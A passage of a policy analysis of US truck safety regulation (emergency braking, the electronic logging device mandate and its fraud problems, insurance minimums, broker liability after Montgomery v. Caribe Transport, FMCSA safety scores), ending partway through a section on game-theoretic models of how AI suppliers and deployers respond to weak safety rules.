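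Published ratings probably affect how well AEB works more than whether a vehicle has it. IIHS tests let a car buyer compare two systems, and a carmaker with a poor score can lose sales. NHTSA and FMCSA noted that truck makers had no standard performance measure to aim for. The lack of one could help explain why the Cascadia could stop for a stationary car at 50 mph but hit one at 15 mph.

The best explanation is that AEB spread where an earlier rule had already required ESC. Cars and heavy tractors must have ESC, so their makers could add AEB for the price of some sensors and software. Most medium-sized trucks have no such requirement, and few have AEB. The smallest heavy vehicles are a partial exception, since AEB is widely available on them without an ESC rule. But their makers also build pickups and vans, and can use the same parts in both.

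Truck makers may also have acted because they expected a mandate. Volvo and Peterbilt made AEB standard after NHTSA had agreed to write a rule, and the ZF manager expected a rule to raise take rates to 25% to 30% by about 2030. The 2021 law covered heavy tractors but not medium-sized trucks, so the vehicles most likely to face a mandate were also the ones that already had ESC. This makes it hard to separate the effect of an expected mandate from the effect of already having ESC. If the agencies abandoned the rule and truck makers kept AEB standard, the expected mandate would look less important.

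## Electronic logging devices, required of carriers

Since December 2017, most American carriers that cross state lines have had to fit their trucks with an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine and records the driver's working hours. Unlike the brake rules, which applied to truck makers, the ELD rule applies to carriers, so it covers most trucks already on the road. It also makes some carriers buy a device they would pay to avoid, because an accurate log is evidence against anyone who breaks the limits on working hours.

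### Hours limits and paper logs

Federal rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, before taking 10 hours off. Drivers must also stop driving after 60 hours of work in seven days or 70 in eight. These limits are meant to keep exhausted people from driving. Levinson, in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, dates the first federal limits to 1937 and writes that truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded them ever since when it was profitable.

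Paper logs made this easy, because drivers filled them in by hand. Suppose a driver arrived at a warehouse at 8 a.m., waited four hours to load and then drove until midnight with an hour's break. The driver would have driven for 11 hours but finished 16 hours after starting work. On a paper log, the driver could write that work had started at noon.

An ELD records when the truck moves, along with the time, location and mileage, so a driver can't easily pass off driving as rest. When the truck is parked, the driver still enters whether the time was work or rest, and the ELD can't detect whether an off-duty driver is asleep.

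Congress ordered the mandate in 2012, and FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) set the technical standards and required carriers to use the devices. Enforcement began on 18 December 2017 but was light until 1 April 2018, when penalties increased. Carriers with an older type of recorder had until December 2019 to replace it. Trucks older than model year 2000 are exempt, and the U.S. Department of Transportation lists FMCSA's decision to keep that exemption among its recent measures to help truckers.

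### Why large carriers bought them first

Some of the largest carriers had used electronic logs since the early or middle 2000s, according to Lockridge's *ELD Mandate* (2022). One reason may be that the devices save more in paperwork than they cost. FMCSA expected an ELD to cost $166 to $419 a year and save $809 a year in paperwork for each driver, as FreightWaves' *DOT* reports. A large carrier can also see in real time which drivers have hours left, which helps it assign loads, and can check on thousands of drivers it rarely sees.

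An owner-operator has no office staff to save money on, so the calculation is different. Even so, suppose the owner-operator saves the full $809, buys the $419 device, and keeps $1 a mile after running costs, as in the earlier speed-limiter example. The $390 gain disappears if keeping accurate logs reduces driving by 390 miles a year, which is less than one full day on the road.

Large carriers also stood to lose less driving time. Before the mandate, inspectors found hours violations in 10.7% of inspections of independent owner-operators but only 0.85% of those at larger carriers, according to Overdrive's *Study*. Equipment explains part of the difference. A large carrier can keep spare trailers at a customer's warehouse, so its driver drops one trailer, hooks up a loaded one and leaves. An owner-operator with one trailer has to wait while the customer loads it, and the wait counts toward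 the 14-hour limit.

### Fewer violations, but no fewer crashes

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used large carriers' earlier adoption of ELDs to test the mandate's effect. The rule changed little for carriers that already had ELDs, so their records give some idea of what would have happened to other carriers without it. Economists call this method difference in differences. If small carriers' crashes rose by 4% while early adopters' fell by 2%, for example, the method would attribute a rise of about six percentage points to the mandate.

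The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. A crash is recordable if it kills someone, sends someone for immediate medical treatment or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. The control group was eight large early adopters according to a University of Arkansas summary, or seven according to Lockridge.

Drivers' logs improved a great deal. Supply Chain Dive reports that hours violations fell from 6% of inspections before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement, though Overdrive gives the last figure as 2.9%. The researchers write in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the worst violations fell by more than 50%, which fits either figure. Among independent owner-operators, the rate fell to 6%, where it seemed to level off. The researchers think inspections are too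 rare to deter everyone.

Crashes did not follow. Overdrive gives weekly averages from an early version of the study, which compare the period before the mandate with the first five months of strict enforcement:

| Trucks owned by the carrier | Crashes a week before | Crashes a week after | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent owner-operators) | 154 | 160 | +4% | +35% |
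| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +2% | +17.5% |
| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +3% | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | −1% | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | −3% | +6% |
| More than 1,000 | 244 | 240 | −2% | +12% |

The increases in the headlines were larger. Lockridge reports that crashes rose 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The 11.6% comes from comparing 2018 with the same months of 2017. This avoids comparing winter with summer but probably includes the months of light enforcement, when crashes were unusually frequent across the industry.

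These percentages don't account for how far the trucks drove. If owner-operators drove 10% further in 2018, that would explain most of the 11.6% increase. Scott and colleagues tried to control for distance by including an index of freight spending, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections in their statistical models. These are indirect measures, since freight spending can rise because prices rise, and a carrier can drive more without registering again. With those controls, they still found no improvement among small carriers relative to large ones, and some evidence that small carriers' crashes had increased.

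The evidence that crashes didn't fall much is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rose. Even the 4% increase for owner-operators in the table could be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in 20, and bad weather or heavier traffic would make such changes more common.

The control group is another weakness. It consists of eight of the country's largest carriers, which differ from one-truck operators in their freight, customers and response to a busy market. If 2018 would have been a worse year for small carriers anyway, the estimated effect of the mandate would include that difference. The test also covers only five months of strict enforcement, when drivers were still learning how to plan a day around the device.

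### Making up lost time

Scott and colleagues think drivers responded to accurate logs by driving faster. Carriers pay most long-distance drivers by the mile. Before, a driver averaging 60 mph could cover 720 miles in 12 hours and record only 11. With accurate logs, the driver has to average 65.5 mph to cover the same distance in 11 hours, which gives the truck 19% more kinetic energy. A driver who stays at 60 mph loses pay for 60 miles.

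Delays make the pressure worse. Balthrop told Lockridge that a driver whose dashboard shows 20 minutes left has every incentive to rush. With a paper log, the same driver could have arrived half an hour late and adjusted the entry.

Economists call this offsetting behaviour, meaning that people who have to be safer in one respect take more risk in another. Scott and colleagues call it offence displacement, a term from criminology, because the driver swaps an illegal act that the device records for one that it doesn't.

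The pattern of violations fits this explanation. Unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding, tailgating and improper lane changes, rose most among owner-operators, who had also broken the hours limits most often. The university's summary of the published article gives a 26% increase for single-truck carriers, less than the raw 35% in the table.

The number of recorded violations also depends on how many drivers the police stop. FMCSA says electronic logs save officers time, which frees them for other enforcement. That could have led to more speeding citations even if nobody drove faster. But it should have affected carriers of every size, so it doesn't explain why the increase was largest for owner-operators.

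Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he said that industry-wide speeding violations fell dramatically from the eight months before April 2018 to the eight months after. He credited the tracking systems that carriers often buy with their ELDs, which show managers each truck's speed. That explanation could hold for fleets with managers, while owner-operators, who have no manager, could still have a reason to speed. Bryan's claim is harder to reconcile with the table, in which violations rose for carriers of every size. He counted only speeding and used different months, which may account for some of the disagreement.

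If the explanation is right, the hours limits and speed limiters affect each other. Accurate logs leave fewer drivers with spare hours, and an owner-operator with no spare hours can lose money by slowing down.

The researchers suggested more flexible hours limits, so that small carriers would lose less driving time to long waits at warehouses. FMCSA revised the limits in September 2020.

### What FMCSA had forecast

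In 2015 the government predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The carriers in the study had about 1,717 crashes a week before the mandate, or 89,000 a year, so preventing 1,844 would reduce the total by only 2%, which would be hard to detect.

The forecast is easier to test on small carriers, which had the most to change. If the whole predicted benefit had gone to carriers with 20 or fewer trucks, their crashes would have fallen by about 5.5%, from 650 a week to 614, but they rose to 668. The comparison is rough because the forecast also covered carriers outside the study, but it suggests that the mandate had less safety benefit for small carriers than FMCSA expected, at least in the first few months.

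Later research hasn't found the missing benefit. Elking (2022) also used difference in differences to compare road deaths before and after the mandate, and concluded that the mandate had failed to reduce them. But that result is weak evidence against the forecast, because a study of this kind would almost certainly miss such a small benefit. Truck crashes kill more than 4,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Bayesian criterion‐based assessments of recurrent event models*, a statistical study of truck drivers, so saving 26 lives would reduce deaths by less than 1%.

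The government could not show that the mandate reduced crashes either. FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023) was supposed to analyse how effective the devices were. According to FreightWaves, it reported that the share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021. These rates are much lower than those in the study, presumably because they count fewer kinds of violation. FMCSA said that new hours limits, exemptions during the Covid pandemic and a new drug-testing database made the mandate's effect on crashes difficult to isolate.

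Lockridge notes that fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4% from 2016 to 2020. This is poor evidence against ELDs because much else changed over those years, including how people drove during the pandemic.

Overdrive notes that research from before the mandate had linked ELDs to fewer crashes at larger firms. But those firms had chosen to buy the devices, and a carrier that wants to know when its drivers are tired will probably act on what it learns, while one that buys the cheapest device to avoid a fine may ignore the same data. The mandate made small carriers' logs much more accurate, but it could not make those carriers manage their drivers as the early adopters did.

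Fewer hours violations were supposed to reduce driver fatigue, which was supposed to reduce crashes. But drivers can still be tired if they spend the extra time off awake. Less fatigue also may not reduce crashes if drivers speed, especially since the university's summary describes unsafe driving as much more closely linked to fatal truck crashes than fatigue is. FMCSA could therefore reduce hours violations without making trucking safer.

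### Devices that help drivers cheat

FMCSA did not test ELDs before carriers bought them. Each supplier declared that its own product met the specifications, and FMCSA added it to a public list of registered devices. Lockridge writes that critics have objected to this system since the mandate took effect.

A supplier has an unusual reason to abuse such a system, because some customers prefer a defective product. No carrier wants brakes that fail, but a carrier that plans to break the hours limits will want an ELD that hides the violations. Some ELDs cost only a few dollars a month, so a supplier that can't compete on price or quality may still attract customers by offering to change their logs.

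Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports that FMCSA recently accused some suppliers of letting carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was moving. FMCSA alleges that others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. It also alleges that some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, which makes the driving time look shorter. A 650-mile trip takes ten hours at 65 mph but only five at 130 mph.

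*Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that a driver showed Derek Barrs, the head of FMCSA, how a supplier could reset the driver's device. The problem extends beyond tiny carriers. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* describes sworn statements in which drivers at a 200-truck fleet alleged that an editing service routinely gave them extra hours.

Fleets that inspectors have cited for tampering with ELDs have a 56% higher crash rate, according to a forthcoming report referenced in FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026). This suggests that tampering is a useful warning sign, even if accurate logs did not reduce crashes. It doesn't show that tampering causes the crashes, since a fleet that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes or hire bad drivers.

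### Revocations and tighter vetting

FMCSA can remove a device from its list, and it has done so much more often since 2025. It revoked 21 devices in 2024 and 38 in 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025) and *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) reports that the total since January 2025 had reached 79 by 20 May 2026. On 12 November 2026 FMCSA removed a record 133 devices at once, of which it revoked 121 and the suppliers withdrew 12.

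These numbers measure enforcement better than they measure fraud. A device can lose its registration for failing a technical requirement, and the recent surge may reflect closer scrutiny by FMCSA rather than more cheating by suppliers.

Revoking a device also punishes carriers that bought it in good faith. After the May removals, they had 60 days to go back to paper logs and find a replacement. A small carrier has no practical way to test an ELD before buying it, and until recently being on the government's list meant only that the supplier had vouched for the product.

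A supplier could also register a revoked device again, much as chameleon carriers register under new names. FMCSA has admitted that its old system made this easier, according to NEFI (2025), a fuel dealers' association. Two of the devices that FMCSA revoked in May 2026 shared an address and ownership with the device in the allegations at the 200-truck fleet. *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) reports researchers' findings that dozens of registered ELDs may run on the same underlying software, so a fault can remain in other brands after FMCSA bans one.

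FMCSA still lets suppliers certify their own devices, but in December 2025 it began checking suppliers and devices more closely before registration. Wiseman (2025), in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*, called this the biggest change to approvals since the mandate began, but noted that it stopped short of the independent certification that Canada requires.

A more thorough change would need a new rule. In 2022 FMCSA asked for comments on revising the ELD requirements, including whether to adopt independent certification. It planned to publish a proposal in May 2026, according to Lockridge, but FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs* later gave the date as November. FleetOwner's *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda* says the proposal is meant to streamline and clarify the specifications, so it may not include a new way of approving devices.

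Both the American Trucking Associations and OOIDA, the owner-operators' group, supported the November removals (Guthrie 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*). The two groups often disagree about equipment, but they agree here because honest carriers of any size lose loads to rivals whose drivers work beyond the legal limit. The American Trucking Associations also wants independent certification, with repeat reviews as the technology changes.

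Independent testing would catch devices that record driving time badly. It would be less effective against a supplier whose support staff edit the logs afterwards, because the device itself could record accurately and pass the test. Catching those edits requires an investigator to compare the logs with records that the supplier doesn't control, such as fuel receipts. The 2015 rule requires carriers to keep supporting documents, but roadside inspectors see mainly the log, and Overdrive reports that wholesale fabrication is hard for them to detect.

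## Insurance minimums and the liability of freight brokers

Carriers might buy safety equipment even if no rule required it, if insurers charged them less for having it or if customers refused to hire carriers with poor safety records. Federal law already requires carriers to hold liability insurance. Since May 2026, crash victims have also been able to sue freight brokers, the firms that choose carriers for shippers, more easily.

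### A minimum from 1980

A carrier that hauls general freight across state lines must have at least $750,000 of liability insurance. *Bill in House Would Raise Minimum Insurance for Motor Carriers* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Congress chose that figure when it deregulated trucking in 1980 and has never raised it. The requirement took effect in 1985. Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* describes a report to Congress in which FMCSA estimates that the minimum would be about $2.2 million in 2024 dollars if it had kept up with core consumer prices, and $3.7 million if it had kept up with medical prices.

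Most crashes cost far less than the minimum. Lockridge reports that when FMCSA studied the question in 2014, only 1% cost more. But the U.S. Department of Transportation said at the time that severe and critical injuries can cost over $1 million, and a few crashes with such injuries can account for much of the total harm. Suppose a group of carriers has 100 crashes, of which 99 cost $50,000 each and one costs $5 million. A $750,000 policy would not cover $4.25 million of the $9.95 million total, or 43%.

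FreightWaves' *FMCSA spotlights trucking’s multi-million dollar insurance gap* reports that the median "nuclear" verdict has reached $51 million, 68 times the insurance minimum. The industry uses that term only for exceptionally large jury awards, so the figure doesn't represent typical cases. FMCSA doesn't know how often the minimum falls short today, because it has tried and failed to get detailed claims data from insurers.

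Congress has considered raising the insurance minimum several times. In 2012 it discussed a $1 million minimum but asked for a study instead. In July 2020 the House passed a bill with a $2 million minimum (FreightWaves, *How a $1.25 million insurance liability hike may affect owner-operators*), but it did not become law. FMCSA formed a team in 2014 to work on a rule, but FMCSA (2026) told Congress it had no rulemaking under way. The latest bill, from April 2026, would raise the minimum to $5 million and index it to inflation. An earlier version from 2023 never reached a subcommittee vote (Commercial Carrier Journal, *Bill to hike insurance minimum to $5 million reintroduced*, 2026).

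Small carriers strongly oppose these bills. Tank Transport's *OOIDA Opposes Motor Carrier Insurance Adjustment* reports the owner-operators' estimate that a $2 million minimum would at least double premiums, so a trucker paying $10,000 a year would pay $20,000. The extra $10,000 is five times what a carrier with a 1% margin earns from an average truck. Carriers that already have $2 million of coverage would pay nothing extra, so small carriers would struggle to pass the full cost on to shippers.

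The invented group of 100 crashes gives some reason to doubt that premiums would double. Insurers would pay $5.7 million for those crashes with a $750,000 limit, $6.95 million (22% more) with a $2 million limit, and 75% more than the first figure with a $5 million limit. Real premiums could rise more than this, since victims' lawyers may ask for more when there is more insurance. Without the claims data that FMCSA couldn't get, it is hard to know who is right.

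OOIDA also told Congress that there is no correlation between insurance coverage and highway safety, according to FreightWaves' *Independent truckers warn against crash liability proposal*. Whether more insurance would improve safety depends on how insurers set premiums. A carrier that can't afford a premium reflecting the harm it is likely to do probably shouldn't be in business, but if insurers can't tell a careful owner-operator from a dangerous one, a higher minimum drives out both.

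### Do insurers reward safety equipment?

The device in the earlier example costs $1,000 and makes a $5 million crash less likely. If insurers priced the device perfectly, a higher insurance minimum could persuade a judgment-proof carrier to buy it. With a $2 million policy and $100,000 of its own assets at risk, the carrier would gain $1,050 a year, barely enough to justify buying the device.

If the insurer ignores the device when setting premiums, a higher minimum slightly weakens the carrier's incentive to install it. A carrier with $700,000 of cover gains $50 a year because the device reduces the risk to its own assets. With $5 million of cover, those assets are already safe, so the device is worth nothing to the carrier unless its premium depends on its crash record.

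Murray's research and later comments suggest that insurers often ignore equipment, with the possible exception of cameras. Even a fair discount might be too small to notice. With a $700,000 policy, it would be $350 a year, or 3.5% of a $10,000 premium. To offer it, an insurer would have to verify the device and keep checking that it works.

FreightWaves' *Raising the trucking insurance minimum is overdue* cites new research finding that insurers give the least scrutiny to the carriers with the worst safety profiles. A low minimum could be one reason, because an insurer that can lose at most $750,000 on a crash has less reason to investigate a carrier than one that can lose $5 million. But the article argues for a higher minimum, and the pattern could have other causes. For example, dangerous carriers may look for insurers that ask few questions.

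### Carriers that start again

An insurer can charge a carrier more after a crash only if it recognises the carrier. Suppose a crash would raise a carrier's annual premium from $10,000 to $15,000 for three years. A chameleon carrier that reopens as a new company avoids paying an extra $15,000 over the three years if the new company's insurer treats it as an ordinary newcomer. Insurers could charge all new carriers more, but honest newcomers would then pay higher premiums to cover the chameleons' risk.

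Customers can be fooled in the same way. Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson gave thousands of loads to double-brokering chameleon carrier* describes court documents from a case against C.H. Robinson, the largest American freight broker. BLF Truck Transportation had passed a load to another carrier, a practice called double brokering, before a crash that killed a family of four on Christmas Eve. Lawyers in the case said records showed BLF had moved around 900 loads for C.H. Robinson. Double brokering defeats even a careful check because the carrier that the broker examines is not the one that drives the truck.

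C.H. Robinson has responded to criticism over chameleon carriers by saying that the media misunderstood its role as a broker and that its network is among the safest in trucking. There seems to be no national count of carriers that reopen, so it is hard to say how much they weaken the incentives that insurance creates.

### Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II

In 2017 Shawn Montgomery had stopped his tractor-trailer beside an Illinois highway when a truck veered off course and hit it. He lost a leg. The driver worked for the carrier Caribe Transport II, and C.H. Robinson had arranged the shipment. Montgomery sued the driver and both companies.

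Montgomery accused the broker, C.H. Robinson, of negligent hiring, which means failing to take reasonable care when choosing a contractor for work that could injure people. FMCSA had given Caribe a "Conditional" safety rating, allegedly after finding problems with its driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crash rate. He argued that C.H. Robinson knew, or should have known, that hiring such a carrier was likely to lead to crashes.

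The lower courts dismissed the claim because of preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, and never considered whether the broker had been careless. A 1994 law bars states from enforcing rules "related to a price, route, or service" of a carrier or broker, but makes an exception for a state's authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the exception covered claims against brokers, which don't own trucks or employ drivers.

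The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Montgomery in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* on 14 May 2026. Justice Barrett reads "with respect to" in its ordinary sense of "concerning". Requiring a broker to choose carriers with ordinary care concerns the trucks that will carry goods, so the exception applies.

C.H. Robinson objected that this reading would let the exception cancel the whole ban. Barrett answered that states still can't enforce rules about prices or routes that have nothing to do with safety. The company's better argument was that another part of the same law, which has no safety exception, bars states from regulating brokers' services within a single state. Under this reading, Congress allowed lawsuits over trips between states but not over trips within one, which seems odd. Barrett conceded that the reason was not obvious, but wrote that it was "better to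 live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute".

The ruling sends the case back to the lower courts. To hold C.H. Robinson liable for the crash, Montgomery still has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness led to the injury.

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed with the result but thought the case was close. Kavanaugh pointed out that Congress requires carriers, but not brokers, to hold liability insurance, which suggests that Congress did not expect victims to sue brokers. But federal rules set almost no standards for how brokers should judge safety, beyond requiring them to pick a registered carrier. Kavanaugh doubted that Congress meant to free brokers from state lawsuits as well.

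Kavanaugh also stressed that brokers should not routinely have to pay for truck crashes. A broker that acts reasonably and hires reputable carriers should win if sued, and state law usually requires a close enough link between the broker's choice and the injury. But he accepted that state courts can be unpredictable, that brokers may face large legal and insurance bills even when they win, and that consumers will pay some of the cost. Brokers can ask Congress to change the law. These comments may influence other courts, but only two justices signed them.

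### Why suing the broker might help

A large broker has much more to lose than a carrier with four trucks. If a broker that chooses a carrier badly can be liable for the harm that the carrier and its insurer can't cover, the broker has a reason to prefer safer carriers, and carriers have a reason to become safer to get loads. Ohio and 28 other states made a similar argument to the court.

This works less well for small brokers. There are about 28,000 brokers, according to the opinion, and they arrange around a third of American freight. Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026) puts the industry's size at roughly $16 billion. That averages about $570,000 per broker. Many brokers probably couldn't pay for a $5 million crash either, and no federal rule requires them to insure against one.

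Negligence law also rewards brokers for choosing carriers whose selection they can defend, and these aren't necessarily the safest carriers. Daniel Ilg, who runs a brokerage in Illinois, told Claims Journal that the company used to have 15,000 to 18,000 carriers available and now has a little over 8,000. Ilg doesn't think the others suddenly became unsafe. The company now uses only government safety data and ignores what its staff have learned from years of working with a carrier, because the data is more likely to hold up in court.

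A broker that drops a safe carrier usually has to pay a little more for another truck, but a broker that chooses an unsafe one could go bankrupt. Brokers that are unsure whether a carrier is safe will therefore reject too many, as long as other carriers are available.

### What brokers and insurers have changed

C.H. Robinson tightened its requirements within weeks. According to Land Line's *C.H. Robinson tightens carrier standards after Supreme Court loss* (2026), it now offers loads only to carriers with at least $1 million of liability insurance. It has stopped using carriers with a Conditional rating, makes newly registered carriers wait seven days, and excludes carriers it considers high-risk by its own measures. The company said the carriers it had notified accounted for less than 1% of North American truckload volume.

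The broker's insurance requirement raises the minimum for carriers that haul its freight, while Congress has declined to raise it for the whole industry. None of the published changes concerns a truck's safety equipment, so a carrier that installs automatic emergency braking gains nothing from these rules unless the system eventually improves the carrier's safety record.

Pressure on brokers increased in July, when a Texas jury recommended $604 million in damages against the broker C.H. Robinson and two other defendants. In 2021, a truck had hit stopped traffic in Mississippi, killing four people, including its driver. Lockridge (2026) reports in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* that the jury gave C.H. Robinson the largest share of responsibility. The company plans to appeal. It says the carrier had safely completed almost 270 loads for it, had the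 highest federal safety rating, and kept that rating after a review of the crash.

If that account is right, the verdict fits poorly with Kavanaugh's assurance that a broker will be safe if it hires reputable carriers. But the plaintiffs also argued that C.H. Robinson controlled the shipment closely enough to be responsible for the crash, so the verdict may not show how juries will judge the choice of carrier. That argument also gives brokers a reason to be less involved in carriers' operations. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes the difficulty of overseeing carriers properly without controlling how they operate. A broker that told carriers which equipment to use might strengthen a claim that it was in control.

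Insurers are also reacting, though mostly to brokers' risk. Claims Journal reports that premiums are soaring for some firms. Gen Re, which insures other insurers, advises insurers to reassess how they price and accept this business, and says observers expect brokers to move toward larger carriers. By September, Wolfe (2026) was describing brokers as "locking in with vetted, established fleets" in *The for-hire market is rewriting broker-carrier relations*.

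Some of the carriers they drop may be safe. Ernesto Charbonier, who owns one truck, had hauled more than 200 loads for C.H. Robinson over about three years when the company locked him out of its load board. According to Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson 'trimming' carrier base after SCOTUS decision* (2026), inspectors had never ordered him off the road, although he had some minor working-hours violations. Other brokers soon offered him work, but Charbonier said he would have been "grasping at straws" if this had happened during the previous three years, when freight was scarce.

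When a broker drops a dangerous carrier, the risk may just move to another broker with lower standards, or with too little money to worry about a lawsuit.

### Safety records that brokers can trust

Brokers can reward safe carriers only if they can identify them, and the government's safety ratings cover few carriers. Land Line reports that 94% of more than two million active interstate carriers have no rating. The Supreme Court counted just over 780,000 carriers, so the larger total probably includes many that rarely haul freight for hire. FMCSA finalised about 4,000 ratings in a typical year, before the number fell in 2025. Dills (2026), in *FMCSA safety ratings fall off a cliff*, calculates that at that pace it would take 268 years to rate every registered for-hire carrier.

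FMCSA also scores carriers every month, using roadside inspections and crashes. It uses the scores to decide which carriers to investigate, and it warns readers not to judge a carrier's overall safety from them. A 2015 law made FMCSA hide from the public freight carriers' percentiles, which rank each carrier against similar ones, and the alerts that marked a carrier for attention. According to FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System*, the public can still see inspections, crashes and most of the underlying measures, but not the crash score. Bus companies' results remain fully public.

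Brokers still ranked carriers after the percentiles were hidden. C.H. Robinson's notices refer to its own scoring model, which uses FMCSA's data, and other brokers buy scores from vetting companies. Small carriers had good reason to object to official rankings that could mislead, but the private rankings they now face may be no better and are harder to check.

The biggest problem with any of these scores is small sample sizes. Suppose a large carrier and a small carrier each have a 20% chance of a violation at any inspection. The large carrier, with 300 inspections, will nearly always have a recorded rate between 15% and 25%. The small carrier, with three inspections, has a 51% chance of a perfect record and a 49% chance of a recorded rate of 33% or more. A broker that rejects any carrier above 30% would keep the large carrier and reject the small one about half the time, even though they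 are equally safe.

David Owen, the president of an association of small trucking companies, recalled that a designer of the scoring system had said the smallest fleets don't have enough accidents to measure. A broker that wants to be able to defend its choice can avoid this uncertainty by hiring large carriers, whose records are more informative.

Brokers also typically can't see drivers' safety records, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Montgomery's lawyers say the driver had been cited for careless driving months earlier. They also say that Caribe had at least three crashes in about five months, which a broker could have found more easily.

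### Who disputes a crash

A crash record can make a carrier look dangerous even when the carrier did nothing wrong. FMCSA lets carriers request a review of certain crashes, such as those where another vehicle hit the truck from behind. If FMCSA agrees that the carrier couldn't have prevented the crash, it leaves the crash out of the carrier's score. Large carriers are far more likely than small ones to request these reviews.

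*The consequences of self‐reporting biases* (Scott and Balthrop, 2021) found that large for-hire carriers were over 40 times more likely than independent drivers to report that they were not at fault, after allowing for time, location and weather. The data covered crashes from June 2017 to August 2018, when the Crash Preventability Program was new. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Shows Unintended Consequences of the Crash Preventability Program* (2020) attributes the gap to large carriers' better technology and greater knowledge of the rules.

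Disputing crashes can make large carriers look safer than small ones that are equally safe. In a hypothetical case, each group has 100 crashes over the same number of miles, 25 of them unavoidable. If the large carriers dispute all 25 and the small ones dispute none, the records show 75 crashes for the large carriers and 100 for the small ones, so the large carriers look 25% safer. Scott and Balthrop found a distortion of the same size in real data. Counting only at-fault crashes, instead of all crashes, made large firms look 25% safer relative to independents.

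Scott and Balthrop found that removing crashes judged not to be the carrier's fault didn't make the records better at predicting future crashes. It should have if large carriers had really had more crashes that weren't their fault.

The programme has since grown. Carriers requested 39,133 reviews between May 2020 and December 2022, according to PrePass, a trucking services company. About 72.5% of the crashes were eligible, and FMCSA found 96% of those not preventable, so about 27,000 crashes were removed from carriers' scores. A carrier that requests a review of an eligible crash will therefore almost certainly benefit. Yet Overdrive's *Preventable or not?* reports anecdotal evidence that small carriers still use the programme less.

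Scott and Balthrop recommend that FMCSA check at least a sample of undisputed crashes, and that it label successfully disputed crashes instead of deleting them. If FMCSA won't make such changes, they would prefer that it end the programme. Owen wants Congress to make FMCSA rate carriers promptly and in large numbers. This would help brokers, but the agency would have to do far more investigations than it ever has.

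Congress could also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects brokers from these lawsuits if they make certain checks. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists this as a possible response to the ruling. A safe harbour could stop brokers from dropping carriers they know to be safe, but only if the required checks also worked for small carriers. Checking equipment might help, because a broker can't learn much from a one-truck carrier's three inspections but could ask for proof that the truck has working automatic emergency braking.

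## Two economic models of AI suppliers and deployers

Trucking regulators have put some safety duties on the companies that build trucks and others on the companies that run them. AI regulators face a similar choice between AI suppliers and deployers. Two recent game-theoretic models predict how each kind of firm would respond, but their predictions differ on whether a rule that applies only to deployers can make AI products less safe.

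In both models, the supplier and the deployer care only about profit, and the supplier moves first. To solve such a game, an economist works out how the deployer would respond to each choice the supplier could make, then finds the most profitable choice for a supplier that foresees those responses.

### How a weak floor can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supplier that brings an AI system to some level of safety and a deployer that can then raise that level. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms split the revenue in agreed proportions. Each firm's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the added safety quadruples the cost.

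In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's safety, each firm's cost equals the square of the safety it adds, and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875. Neither firm gains by adding more, because another 0.01 of safety would raise its share of revenue by 0.005 and its costs by 0.0051.

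Suppose a regulator now requires the deployer's product to have a safety of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule gives the supplier a reason to stop contributing. Without the rule, a supplier that added nothing would earn 0.125, because the deployer would still add 0.25. With the rule, the deployer has to reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The supplier then receives half of 0.49, or 0.245, and spends nothing.

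The deployer also receives 0.245 but spends 0.2401 (0.49 squared), so its profit is 0.0049. It stays in the market because leaving would earn it nothing. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the deployer's profit falls from 75% of its revenue to 2%.

The table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to several floors:

| Floor on supplier | Floor on deployer | Supplier adds | Deployer adds | Safety | Supplier earns | Deployer earns |
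|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
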